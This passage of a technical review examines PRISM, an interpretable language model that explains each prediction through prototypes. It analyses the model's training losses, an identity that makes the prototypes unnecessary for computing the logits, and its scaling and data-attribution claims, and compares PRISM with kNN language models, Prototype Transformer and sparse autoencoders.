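L_CE is the usual cross-entropy. L_RES is the average squared length of the residual, so lowering it makes the active prototypes account for more of the hidden state. L_R1 pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the batch, and L_R2 pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. For the largest model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Ley and colleagues weighted the four losses by 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively.

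The two clustering losses, L_R1 and L_R2, are adapted from the terms R₁ and R₂ in the digit network of Li and colleagues, but use cosine similarity instead of squared distance. Like those terms, they do not depend on the correct answer. A hidden state moves towards its nearest prototype whichever token came next, which avoids the conflict that class-based losses would create over "tea" and "coffee".

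The two accounts of PRISM define these losses slightly differently. Ley and Adebayo use the plain cosines, so L_R1 pulls on every prototype in every batch. In their mathematical analysis, Ley and colleagues use the activations that remain after the top-k selection. With these activations, a prototype that no position selects has an activation of zero everywhere, so the clustering losses don't move it and it could stay unused for a long time.

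The clustering losses and the choice of active prototypes depend only on directions, so training can adjust the prototypes' lengths to reduce the residual. In the example above, shortening both active prototypes to 56% of their length would reduce the squared length of the residual from 16 to about 2 without changing any cosine. Training can therefore correct much of the double counting.

Prototype coverage, PRISM's measure of how close the prototypes are to the data, also uses cosine similarity. A value of 1 therefore shows that each prototype points in the same direction as some hidden state, but the two vectors may differ in length. In ProtoPNet, projection makes each prototype identical to a vector from the data.

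Ley and Adebayo suggest an optional fifth loss, the average squared cosine between pairs of different prototypes, to keep prototypes from becoming too similar. This average can't reach zero when there are more prototypes than dimensions. For 16,384 prototypes in 1,600 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.00056, and random vectors average 0.00063. The loss can therefore do little more than stop prototypes from becoming more alike during training. Ley and colleagues left it out when training their larger models.

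### Why PRISM does not use projection

Projection would replace each prototype with the hidden state at one position in the training text. In ProtoPNet, the photograph that supplies the patch has one correct label, and the prototype keeps that label. A text position has one observed next token, but its hidden state has to represent a distribution over possible next tokens. The observed token, such as "tea" where "coffee" was also possible, is one draw from that distribution, and a reader who saw it next to a prototype could easily mistake it for the prototype's meaning.

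A single position is also more specific than the pattern a prototype stands for. One prototype in PRISM's largest model completes place names. In its signature, "Francisco" has the highest score, followed by "Diego" and "Antonio". One training text that strongly activates it breaks off after "The Riverwalk in San", and the Riverwalk is in San Antonio. If Ley and colleagues had projected the prototype onto this position, its signature would probably have favoured "Antonio", making the prototype less useful for other cities.

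This is a reason to prefer cluster centres, but it does not rule out projection. The hidden state contains the model's full distribution for its context, so a projected prototype's signature would be all the logits at that position, regardless of which token actually came next. The prototype would be less general, though using more prototypes might make up for some of that.

Without projection, PRISM needs another way to show what a prototype stands for. Ley and Adebayo run the model over the training text once and keep the positions where each prototype has its highest activations. A separate language model then names each prototype, for example "clinical trial boilerplate", based on the passages around these positions and the tokens that score highest in the prototype's signature. These names are only summaries and are not used in the prediction.

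### An example from a children's story

Ley and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a story from TinyStories that breaks off after "with a little". The model has 16 active prototypes at this position, and the paper describes four of them:

| Prototype | Kind of continuation | Tokens it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | idioms and set phrases | "bit" |
| P76 | practical action | "help", "work", "fix" |
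| P884 | less tangible ways to put things right | "love", "care", "kindness", "effort", "creativity" |
| P497 | social support | "help", "love", "patience" |

Each likely word gets its score from a different combination of prototypes. "Bit" depends mainly on P605, which has learned the phrase "a little bit". "Help" depends on both P76 and P497, and "kindness" mainly on P884. The training passages nearest to P884 are about care and love, effort, and creativity, which fits the words whose scores it raises.

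The breakdown is more informative than a list of the most probable tokens because it separates different reasons for predicting a token. Here, "bit" is plausible because it completes a common phrase, and "help" is plausible because it fits what is happening in the story.

The hidden state already contains what the transformer has computed from the story, including which characters need help and with what. The prototypes separate this information into recognisable parts, but they do not show which earlier words produced it.

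The published chart also combines the other 12 active prototypes and the residual in a single column. Readers can see how much the four named prototypes contribute to each word, but not how much of the rest comes from the residual. It would be better to show the residual separately because, as the "coffee" example showed, it can cancel a large contribution from a prototype.

### The same logits without the prototypes

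The formula for the residual has a consequence that matters for everything else PRISM offers. Since r is defined as z − ẑ, adding it to the reconstruction gives

ẑ + r = ẑ + (z − ẑ) = z

and the logits are therefore

ℓ = W(ẑ + r) = Wz

These are exactly the logits the output head would compute without the prototype layer. Ley and Adebayo note that the combined state equals z, but they do not discuss the implications. After training, deleting all the prototypes or replacing them with random vectors would not change the model's predictions.

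In the small example, suppose (5, 0) is the only prototype. Its activation is 0.6, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 4). The prototype now adds 3, 0 and 3 to the logits for "tea", "coffee" and "sand", and the residual adds 0, 4 and −4. The explanation has changed, but the logits are still 3, 4 and −1.

ProtoPNet computes its class scores from the prototype similarities alone, whereas PRISM's sum is an exact rewriting of a calculation that can be done without it. Rudin's description of the displayed similarities as the model's actual computations therefore fits the last step of ProtoPNet better than it fits PRISM.

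PRISM's contributions always add up exactly to the prediction, which is an advantage over saliency maps, which don't have to. But any set of vectors would also add up if a residual made up the difference. Whether PRISM's sum is informative depends on how small the residual is and how closely the prototypes match the training data. Both result from training and have to be measured.

In ProtoPNet, projecting the prototypes onto real patches can alter predictions, so Chen and colleagues proved a theorem to bound the change. In PRISM, because of the identity, projecting the prototypes after training could not change any prediction. It would only change how each logit is divided between the prototypes and the residual.

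Ley and Adebayo call the prototypes' contributions "causally faithful units" that a person can remove or amplify. This is correct if the person changes only one term of the sum and keeps the residual at its original value, as in the experiments on suppressing prototypes. If the person instead deletes the prototype and runs the model again, the layer computes a new residual that makes up for the missing contribution, and the prediction stays the same.

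The prototypes can still affect the model during training. L_RES is lower when a few prototypes can reconstruct the hidden state, and L_R2 is lower when the hidden state is close to a prototype. Gradients from both losses flow back into the transformer and change the hidden states it produces. A PRISM model's predictions therefore differ from a dense baseline's, even though both compute logits from the hidden state in the same way.

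### What the prototypes learn from

The same cancellation affects how the prototypes learn. If a prototype changes slightly, the reconstruction and the residual change by equal and opposite amounts, so the logits and the cross-entropy stay the same. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the prototypes is therefore zero, and the prototypes would learn only from the other three losses.

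A programmer can avoid this by telling the software to treat part of the formula as a constant when it computes gradients. The predictions are the same in every case, but the training signal differs:

| Treated as constant | Does cross-entropy train the prototypes? | How does it reach the transformer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Directly, as in a dense model |
| The whole residual | Yes | Only through the activations |
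| Only the ẑ inside the residual | Yes | Directly and through the activations |

If cross-entropy does train the prototypes, each active one gets a gradient of

αᵢ Wᵀ(π − y)

plus a further term, because the activation itself depends on the prototype. Here π is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. In the small example, suppose that "tea" came next. The gradient would then move the prototype (0, 5) in the direction (0.58, −0.58), which raises its score for "tea" and lowers its score for "coffee". With nothing treated as constant, it wouldn't move the prototype at all.

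Neither Ley and Adebayo nor the later paper specifies which arrangement PRISM uses in training. When Ley and colleagues estimate the influence of training examples, they hold the residual fixed to see how a change in the prototypes would affect a prediction. They introduce this as an assumption of that calculation, which is indirect evidence that training may not hold the residual fixed.

Treating the whole residual as constant seems the least likely choice. The transformer would then learn to predict only through the few activations at each position, and would be unlikely to come close to a dense baseline.

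Whether cross-entropy reaches the prototypes affects what a signature means. If it does not, the prototypes learn to resemble and reconstruct hidden states, and they support certain tokens only because those hidden states do. A signature is then mostly a summary of similar contexts. If cross-entropy does reach the prototypes, it can also push a prototype away from those contexts to improve the prediction, and the clustering losses have to keep it close to them.

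### Prototypes that replace attention

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "prototype" quite differently, for learned vectors inside every layer of a language model. No loss ties these vectors to training examples. The conference's lay summary of the paper compares them to "shared concept channels".

The channels replace self-attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position collect information from earlier ones. Self-attention compares every position with every earlier position, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In Prototype Transformer, each layer has 32 prototypes and compares every position only with those.

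Information passes through a channel in three stages. A write gate compares the vector xⱼ at an earlier position j with each prototype Pₖ and uses softmax to divide the position's information among the channels:

wⱼₖ = softmax over k of (xⱼ · Pₖ / τ)

where τ is a learned constant that makes the division sharper or more even. Each channel then keeps a running average of what it has received:

mₖ = Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) wⱼₖ V(xⱼ) / Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) wⱼₖ, over positions j before the current position i

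Here V is a learned linear map, and βₖ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly a token's weight in the channel decays. With β = 0.9, the weight halves after about 7 further tokens, and with β = 0.99 after about 69. A read gate then compares the current position with the prototypes and mixes the 32 averages accordingly. The model can update each average from its previous value, so the computation per new token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

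Yordanov and colleagues trained Prototype Transformer and three other models of similar size on 250 million tokens of web text. Prototype Transformer reached a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer. Mamba and DeltaNet, which also avoid the quadratic cost, reached 26.5 and 31.5. Another language model compared texts written by the four and ranked Mamba's first and Prototype Transformer's above the ordinary transformer's.

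The small number of channels is a weakness on long texts. Extending the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens worsened the perplexity of a smaller version from 80.7 to 83.0, while the ordinary transformer's improved slightly, from 62.7 to 61.9. Enlarging the hidden states helped more than adding prototypes or layers.

Many of the prototypes had a recognisable theme. Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten texts that activated each prototype most and asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, how clearly one theme stood out. The prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.0 for the attention heads of the ordinary transformer and 5.9 for the better of two sets of features that a sparse autoencoder had found in that transformer. Disrupting a prototype for female people lowered the probability of "women" in the test sentences by 3.1% on average and 16.6% at most. The researchers warn that some prototypes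 mix several themes and that the prototypes' names are approximate.

Prototype Transformer's prototypes carry information that the model needs, so deleting them would change its predictions, whereas deleting PRISM's would not. But each of them represents a theme, not a training example. The texts that activate a channel most show what it responds to, but the design doesn't require the prototype to lie near them. Prototype Transformer therefore explains how information moves through the model, while PRISM is meant to relate the final hidden state to similar places in the training data.

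### Looking up stored text while predicting

Nearest-neighbour language models come much closer to ProtoPNet's idea of comparing an input with real examples. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, start with a finished language model and run it over a collection of text. For every position, they store the vector that the model computes for the context, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the model computes the vector of the current context, finds the k stored vectors closest to it, and lets each of them vote for its token. A neighbour at squared distance d has a vote of exp(−d). The votes, divided by their total, give a distribution p_kNN, which the model mixes with its own:

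p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM

Suppose the three nearest contexts were followed by "tea", "coffee" and "tea", at squared distances of 1, 1 and 2. The votes are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, so "tea" gets 58% of the total. If the language model by itself gives "tea" 30% and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 37%.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the method on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 1,024 neighbours for each prediction. When the store held only the model's training text, the method lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. A larger store of 3 billion tokens helped more, lowering the perplexity of a model trained on 100 million tokens from 19.59 to 13.73. A model trained on all 3 billion tokens, without the store, had a perplexity of 15.17. The method was most useful for names, facts and near-copies of training sentences.

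In this method, the stored examples take part in the prediction, so deleting one of the neighbours immediately changes the probabilities, whereas the training passages that PRISM displays only illustrate its prototypes. The method also deals simply with the problem of the single observed token, because many neighbours with different next tokens together form a distribution.

The drawback is the size of the store. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) explains that the store holds a separate entry for every occurrence of a token, rather than one for each word in the vocabulary. WikiText-103 needs 103 million entries, compared with PRISM's 16,384 prototypes. An explanation with 1,024 neighbours is also too long to read, though Khandelwal and colleagues found that eight were enough to beat the best earlier result. In the main experiment λ was 0.25, so three quarters of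 each prediction still came from the ordinary model, and the neighbours do not explain that part.

Khandelwal and colleagues tried storing vectors from different points in the transformer's last layer. Storing the final output, where PRISM places its prototypes, lowered perplexity on validation text from 17.96 to 17.07, while storing vectors taken just before the layer's last block of computation lowered it to 16.06. They suspect that this block does more to predict the next token than to represent the context. If so, PRISM's prototypes will tend to group contexts by the words likely to follow them, and two passages on unrelated subjects can activate the same prototype because both are likely to continue with a year or a city's name.

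## How much of a prediction the prototypes carry, and at what cost

PRISM's logits would be the same without the prototypes, so neither its accuracy nor the exactness of its sums shows how much the prototypes matter. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* points out that there are infinitely many ways to split a model's activations into directions, and no ground truth for choosing among them.

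### What it means to carry a prediction

Prototypes carry a prediction if the model would make nearly the same one without the residual, that is, if

softmax(Wẑ) ≈ softmax(Wz)

The small example with "tea" and "coffee" failed this test, because the prototypes alone gave "coffee" a probability of 99% instead of 73%.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar requirement in general terms. The parts named in an explanation should account for at least a stated share of the model's prediction, and the explanation should report the rest. It should also let a reader predict what happens when someone changes one of those parts. This test is valid only if training prepared the model for the changed state, because unfamiliarity alone can ruin the model's prediction. Nguyen and Adebayo worked on both this paper and PRISM.

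For a "this looks like that" explanation, the prediction must come from the prototypes, the prototypes must lie near training data, and few enough of them must be active for a person to read. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

### Removing the residual or the prototypes

Ley and colleagues ran this test on a model with 124 million parameters trained on TinyStories. It has 1,024 prototypes, of which 16 are active at each position. They computed the logits from only one of the two parts and measured the cross-entropy on validation text:

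| Logits computed from | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and residual | 1.251 | 3.5 |
| Prototypes only | 1.887 | 6.6 |
| Residual only | 9.327 | about 11,000 |

Removing the residual raises the cross-entropy by 0.636 and lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 29% to 15%. The prototypes therefore account for a large part of the prediction, but the residual also contributes substantially.

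The last row may understate how much useful information the residual contains. The residual is a short vector, so it produces logits that lie close together, and softmax turns these into nearly equal probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The output head never had to predict from such short vectors during training, so this removal fails the validity condition. Predicting from the word frequencies in the stories alone would almost certainly give a perplexity much lower than 11,000.

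The same test on a model trained without the clustering losses gives nearly the same result. Removing the residual raises its cross-entropy by 0.610, and removing the prototypes raises it by 7.921. Both models were trained with L_RES, which makes the residual small, and a small residual is enough to produce this result. The test shows that the active vectors reconstruct the hidden state well, but it does not measure whether they resemble training examples.

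Ley and colleagues also report that prototypes supply 94.1% of the positive support for the correct token's logit. This figure excludes negative contributions, so it can be high even when the residual is large. In the "coffee" example, the prototypes add 8 to the logit and the residual subtracts 4. The prototypes would therefore supply 100% of the positive support, although the residual cancels half of their contribution. The percentage would also rise if a prototype added 5 to every token's logit, even though this would not change any probability.

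### What the clustering losses change

Ley and colleagues trained the same model with four strengths of clustering and measured prototype coverage and weighted target rank. The weighted target rank is the average rank of the correct token in the active prototypes' signatures, weighted by how much each prototype adds to that token's logit. Suppose the next word is "cake". One prototype adds 3 to its logit and ranks it second in its signature, and another adds 1 and ranks it 50th. The weighted rank is (3 × 2 + 1 × 50) / 4 = 14. A low number means that the prototypes behind a prediction specifically favour the word that came next.

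| Clustering | Cross-entropy | Prototype coverage | Weighted target rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 |
| Mild | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 |
| Strong | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 |

Standard clustering raises cross-entropy by 0.008 and perplexity from 3.47 to 3.50. Mild clustering raises them less and still brings most of the benefit. The rank does not fall steadily as clustering gets stronger, so the differences among the last three rows may be due to chance.

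The rise in coverage is the less surprising result, because L_R1 trains each prototype to be similar to its nearest hidden state and coverage measures almost the same thing. Ley and colleagues measure coverage on validation text, so the prototypes are also close to hidden states outside the training data. But a prototype gets a high score if it closely matches a single hidden state in that text, even if it is far from all the others.

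Cosine similarity can also make hidden states look more alike than they are. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that hidden states in language models often share a large common component, their mean. If two states share a component three times as long as the parts that distinguish them, and those parts are unrelated, their cosine similarity is 0.9. In one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, the average similarity between cluster centres was 0.362, and subtracting the mean reduced it to 0.002. The model without clustering shows that coverage is not automatically high, but a good deal of a coverage of 0.94 could still come from this shared component. Comparing that coverage with the similarity of randomly paired hidden states would show how much.

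The weighted rank is better evidence because no loss directly optimises it. Ley and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering with the sentence "she made a big, yummy cake for her best friend's birthday". Without clustering, the prototype that contributes most to "cake" favours "tiger", "gorilla" and "child", while with standard clustering the top contributor favours "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

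Clustering also makes the active prototypes more specific to a context. The proportion of randomly chosen pairs of text positions with no active prototype in common rose from 6.6% without clustering to 26.8% with it. It would be about 78% if the 16 active prototypes at each position were drawn at random from the 1,024. Some prototypes must therefore be active in a large share of contexts, and having one of those in common is weak evidence that two contexts are alike.

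### How many prototypes to use

As the number of active prototypes, k, increases, they carry more of the prediction but become harder to read. The table shows the effect of changing k while keeping the total at 1,024 prototypes.

| Active prototypes k | Cross-entropy | Increase without the residual | Weighted target rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2528 | 0.951 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.2513 | 0.636 | 15.4 |
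| 32 | 1.2502 | 0.364 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 1.2462 | 0.196 | 43.1 |

With 64 active prototypes, removing the residual raises perplexity only from 3.5 to 4.2, so the prototypes carry nearly all of the prediction. But each token's explanation then has 64 entries, many of them only loosely related to the word. With eight active prototypes, the explanation is shorter and its entries are specific, but perplexity without the residual is 9.1. The full model's cross-entropy hardly changes with the number of active prototypes, because the residual always restores the original hidden state.

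A shorter list can be much more specific. In the example "And this is the dragon, he is very big and strong", the prototype that contributes most to "dragon" at k = 16 favours "story", "bird" and "and". At k = 8, the top contributor favours "dragon", "knight" and "king", and the weighted rank falls from 360.2 to 6.7.

Increasing the total number of prototypes, K, can also make them more specific. With k fixed at 16, raising K from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered the average weighted rank from 15.4 to 8.1 and left cross-entropy almost unchanged, but coverage fell from 0.987 to 0.823. One likely reason is that L_R1 is an average over all prototypes, so with four times as many, the pull on each is a quarter as strong. Prototypes that are never active may also receive no pull. Average coverage doesn't show whether every prototype ended up slightly farther from the data or some ended up far from it. For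 example, if four fifths had a coverage of 0.98 and the rest had 0.18, the value without clustering, the average would be 0.82.

### Prototypes and sparse-autoencoder features

Without the clustering losses, PRISM's prototypes are much like the features of a sparse autoencoder. A feature may be only one ingredient of a hidden state. For example, the state after "in San" might be the sum of a feature for place names and a feature for Spanish words, neither of which ever occurs by itself. A prototype, however, is meant to resemble a whole hidden state, so that a person can look up the passages where similar states occurred.

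Prototypes are not especially good at reconstruction, so this resemblance is the main reason to prefer them. Ley and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on the final hidden states of three models and replaced each state with its reconstruction. The table compares the resulting increase in cross-entropy with the increase when each model uses only its own active vectors.

| Model | Own active vectors only | Separate sparse autoencoder |
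|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.636 | 0.262 |
| PRISM without clustering | 0.610 | 0.332 |
| Dense baseline | – | 0.470 |

The right-hand column supports the paper's claim that PRISM's training makes hidden states easier to rebuild from a few vectors. The comparison across each row is less favourable to the prototypes, because a separate autoencoder preserved PRISM's predictions much better than they did, although it may have used a different number of active vectors. The gap is similar without clustering, so the prototypes' closeness to the data is probably not the cause. A more likely cause is that PRISM sets each activation by similarity alone, while an autoencoder learns how much of each feature to add.

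Madsen, Ismail and colleagues object that a sparse autoencoder is trained on a frozen model, so nothing guarantees that its features are the variables the model uses to predict. They cite evidence that autoencoders with random features match fully trained ones on some standard tests. PRISM only partly resolves this objection, because its prototypes shape the hidden states during training but are not needed to compute the logits afterwards.

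Features also vary from one training run to the next. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, repeatedly trained the same kind of autoencoder on the image encoder DINOv2, changing only the random starting values. After they matched the features of two runs as well as possible, the matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54. In one case, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in the other run.

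### Features built from averages of data

Fel and colleagues propose a remedy that lies between a free feature and a prototype. They first group the encoder's activations into 32,000 clusters. An archetypal autoencoder then builds each feature d from the cluster centres cⱼ:

d = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + e, with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Without the correction e, every feature is a weighted average of the centres, so it lies in their convex hull, the region between them. The relaxed version allows a correction of limited length, so a feature can lie slightly outside the hull.

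Fel and colleagues measure grounding by subtracting the average similarity between each feature and its nearest real activation from 1, so a lower score means better grounding. Subtracting that score from 1 gives the counterpart of PRISM's coverage. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.551 and the relaxed archetypal one 0.060, equivalent to coverages of 0.449 and 0.940. Both explained about 89% of the variance in the activations, so on these images better grounding barely changed how much variance was explained.

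However, a weighted average of data points may not resemble any of them. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each vector. For features that mix perpendicular data points, Fel and colleagues prove an upper limit on their score of one minus the largest weight, so a feature that mixes ten such points equally could still score as badly as 0.9. The scores are good in practice, perhaps largely because the published code starts each feature exactly at a cluster centre.

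The starting point also explains the most prominent result, that archetypal features are much more stable across runs. Two runs that use the same centres start with identical features, so their agreement at the end doesn't show that the data led both to the same solution. Brzozowski and Chung tested this on Pythia-160m by starting an ordinary autoencoder from the same centres:

| Autoencoder | Distance between two runs | Variance explained (%) |
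|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 93.7 |
| Archetypal | 0.170 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary, started at the cluster centres | 0.112 | 91.4 |

The ordinary autoencoder with the better start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed far more of its input. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal features random starts, two runs were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders. They tested only one set of training settings on one layer of one language model, so the archetypal constraint may work better with other settings, layers or models.

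PRISM's prototypes start as random numbers, so finding the same prototypes in two runs would be evidence that the data determine them. Ley and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Archetypal autoencoders have the practical advantage of working on models that are already trained. Ley and colleagues tried to give PRISM the same advantage by starting with a dense model trained on TinyStories. They froze the transformer and trained only the prototypes and the output head. In some runs they also added a small adapter that could reshape the final hidden state. In the table, "token similarity" is the average cosine similarity between a hidden state and its nearest prototype, and "prototype share" is the share of positive support for the correct token that comes from the prototypes.

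| Model | Cross-entropy | Prototype share (%) | Prototype coverage | Token similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen transformer | 1.227 | 68.3 | 0.358 | 0.271 |
| Frozen, with adapter | 1.248 | 67.1 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Frozen, with adapter and only L_R1 for clustering | 1.249 | 72.2 | 0.473 | 0.264 |
| PRISM from scratch | 1.251 | 94.1 | 0.987 | 0.869 |

The important result for the converted models is their low coverage. Even the best one reached only 0.473, so its prototypes do not lie close to the passages a person would see next to them. The models' good cross-entropy proves little, because adding prototypes and a residual to a dense model leaves its logits unchanged until someone also trains the head or the adapter.

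This is a failure of the training method, not a fixed limit of dense models. Copying 1,024 real hidden states into the prototypes, which amounts to projection, would immediately raise coverage to 1. It is harder to keep the prototypes close to those states while they reconstruct the other hidden states. Training from scratch makes this easier because the transformer can also move its hidden states towards the prototypes.

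Ley and colleagues looked for signs of this movement in the transformer's last layers. They tested how well the similarity of two hidden states predicts whether the two positions share an active prototype, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PRISM's score rose from 0.718 at layer 10 to 0.939 at the output. The dense model scored between 0.296 and 0.597, but the comparison favors PRISM because its own hidden states determined which prototypes counted as shared. The rise within PRISM is better evidence that the prototypes influence more than the last step.

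When applied to an existing model, the recipe therefore yields a partial breakdown into vectors that are poorly tied to data. Continuing to train the whole transformer might work better, but Ley and colleagues did not try it here. Until someone does, the advantages of PRISM are mostly available to those who can afford to train a language model from scratch. Most companies start from a finished model, as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues noted.

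### From 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters

Ley and colleagues also trained PRISM on general web text. They used FineWeb-Edu and a selection from Nemotron-CC, another web collection, to which they added code and scientific data. They compared each model with a dense baseline trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven tests, mostly of common sense and school science.

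| Text | Parameters | Perplexity: dense | Perplexity: PRISM | Accuracy (%): dense | Accuracy (%): PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron | 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

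The largest FineWeb-Edu model, with 1.6B parameters, matches its baseline in accuracy but has 5% higher perplexity. This doesn't show that the perplexity gap disappears as models grow, because the gap rises from 10% to 14% across the three smaller models, and the 1.6B model uses different settings. It has 32 active prototypes out of 16,384 and weaker clustering losses, while the smaller models have 256 out of 8,192 and stronger losses.

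The losses that Ley and Adebayo reported in December 2025 correspond to the same perplexities as in the later paper for all four baselines and the three smaller PRISM models. Only the 1.6B PRISM model's perplexity changed, falling from 17.1, which was 12% above the baseline, to 16.0 in what the later paper describes as a "later stronger run". The improvement shows that better settings can narrow the gap in perplexity. But the dense baseline did not get a new run, so PRISM's closeness to it may partly come from the extra effort put into PRISM.

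On Nemotron, the gap at 10 billion tokens is 2.35 points. Guessing would average about 36% on these tests, so PRISM loses roughly a sixth of what the dense model gained over guessing. With more training text, PRISM catches up:

| Tokens | PRISM perplexity | PRISM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 17.90 | 47.32 |
| 20 billion | 17.19 | 46.74 |
| 30 billion | 16.62 | 49.09 |
| 40 billion | 15.59 | 49.11 |
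| 50 billion | 15.26 | 49.75 |

PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to pass the accuracy that the dense model reached with 10 billion. The comparison includes no dense model trained on 50 billion tokens, so it doesn't show how large the gap is at equal training length. The fivefold difference may also be exaggerated if the rows come from a single long run, because the early rows would then have been measured before the learning rate had fallen. A model measured at that stage usually performs worse than one from a finished shorter run. The unusually large improvement between 30 and 40 billion tokens would fit this explanation.

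The dip in accuracy at 20 billion tokens comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where PRISM's score fell by six points. Always answering "yes" would score about 62% on BoolQ, and none of the 1.6B models reaches that. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the average therefore mean little, including PRISM's 0.06-point lead on FineWeb-Edu.

The three smaller models have a more basic problem, which is that their explanations are very long. With 256 active prototypes per token, an explanation of 20 tokens has more than 5,000 entries. These models show that the training works at several sizes, but not that the explanations are readable. The largest FineWeb-Edu model has 32 entries per token, which is closer to what a person could check.

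At these sizes, it is also unclear how much of the prediction comes from the prototypes. Coverage stays between 0.943 and 0.997, and the reconstruction error is between 0.059 and 0.087, but the error is hard to interpret without knowing how large the hidden states are. Ley and colleagues report the effect of removing the residual only for TinyStories. The residual could matter more for web text, which contains many rare names and facts that 32 prototypes might capture less well than the phrases of a children's story.

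### Speed and memory

PRISM adds little computation. At 1.6 billion parameters, it processed 40,400 tokens per second during training on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor, or 97.3% of the dense model's 41,500. Its peak memory use was 50.9 gigabytes, compared with 49.1 for the dense model. The benchmark covered 20 training steps after a warm-up and excluded validation and saving the model.

Comparing each token with all 16,384 prototypes adds little computation, about 26 million multiplications against roughly 1.6 billion for the rest of the model. The relative increase is larger in small models, where the same number of prototypes would add 10% more parameters to a network of 124 million.

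### Larger models and independent tests

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of PRISM. The Prototype Transformer of Yordanov and colleagues is not one, because its prototypes need not lie near training examples.

Guide Labs, the company behind PRISM, also built the nearest larger model, which uses a different design. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, about five times the parameters of the largest PRISM model and 27 times the text. Like PRISM, the model writes each logit as a sum of contributions plus a residual, but most of the contributions come from concepts. The company named about 33,000 of these concepts before training, and the model learned roughly 100,000 more by itself.

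Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained models of this design over a thousandfold range of computing power. The interpretable versions performed slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale, and the larger ones routed more of their predictions through concepts and less through the residual. This makes it more plausible that larger models could also make predictions through PRISM's prototypes. The evidence is indirect because concepts have to match labels, whereas prototypes have to stay close to real examples.

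Steerling-8B is itself small by the standards of late 2026. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters, more than 600 times as many as the largest PRISM model.

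## Tracing a prediction to training data

Ley and Adebayo introduced PRISM in December 2025 as an answer to a question that comes up in copyright disputes, which is what training data a language model relies on when it produces an output. If a model completes "we drove across the bridge into San" with "Francisco", for example, "relies on" can mean at least three things.

- **Resemblance:** which training texts have hidden states like the one for this context?
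- **Sensitivity:** which texts would change this trained model's prediction if they had slightly more weight in training?
- **Removal:** what would the model predict if someone deleted certain texts and trained it again?

The answers can differ. The passage about the Riverwalk in San Antonio resembles this context and strongly activates PRISM's prototype for place names, but giving it more weight in training would probably make "Francisco" less likely. A guidebook to San Francisco could make "Francisco" more likely, but deleting it might change nothing, because thousands of other texts contain the name.

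### Looking up the nearest texts

Ley and Adebayo's method needs one run of the model and a table, prepared in advance, of the training positions nearest to each prototype. The attribution of a prediction is

A = Σ αᵢμᵢ, summed over the active prototypes

where αᵢ is the activation and μᵢ divides one unit of credit among the listed texts, usually evenly. If two prototypes have activations of 0.9 and 0.6 and ten texts each, the stronger prototype's texts get 0.09 each and the weaker one's get 0.06. The calculation involves no gradients and no search through the training data.

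This method addresses only resemblance, and only roughly, because the listed texts are near the prototype but not necessarily near the context. Every context that activates a prototype gets the same list from it. The method also doesn't use the predicted token, so the Riverwalk passage would get the same credit whether the model wrote "Francisco" or "Antonio". In the earlier example, one prototype added 4 to the logit for "coffee" and nothing to the logit for "tea", but its texts would get equal credit for both words. The method gives no credit to the residual.

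The table may also leave out most of the data. Ley and Adebayo report that the similarity of the nearest texts levels off after a scan of about 1% of the training data. A scan that stops there finds good illustrations of each prototype, but it can't show whether a particular publisher's books were among the other 99%.

Similarity in the final layer can be a poor guide to where an answer came from. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had supplied each answer. When they ranked the documents by how similar their final-layer vectors were to the query's, they found few of the right ones in any setting. This isn't a direct test of PRISM, because their model had no prototypes and they used one vector per document, while PRISM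 compares individual text positions.

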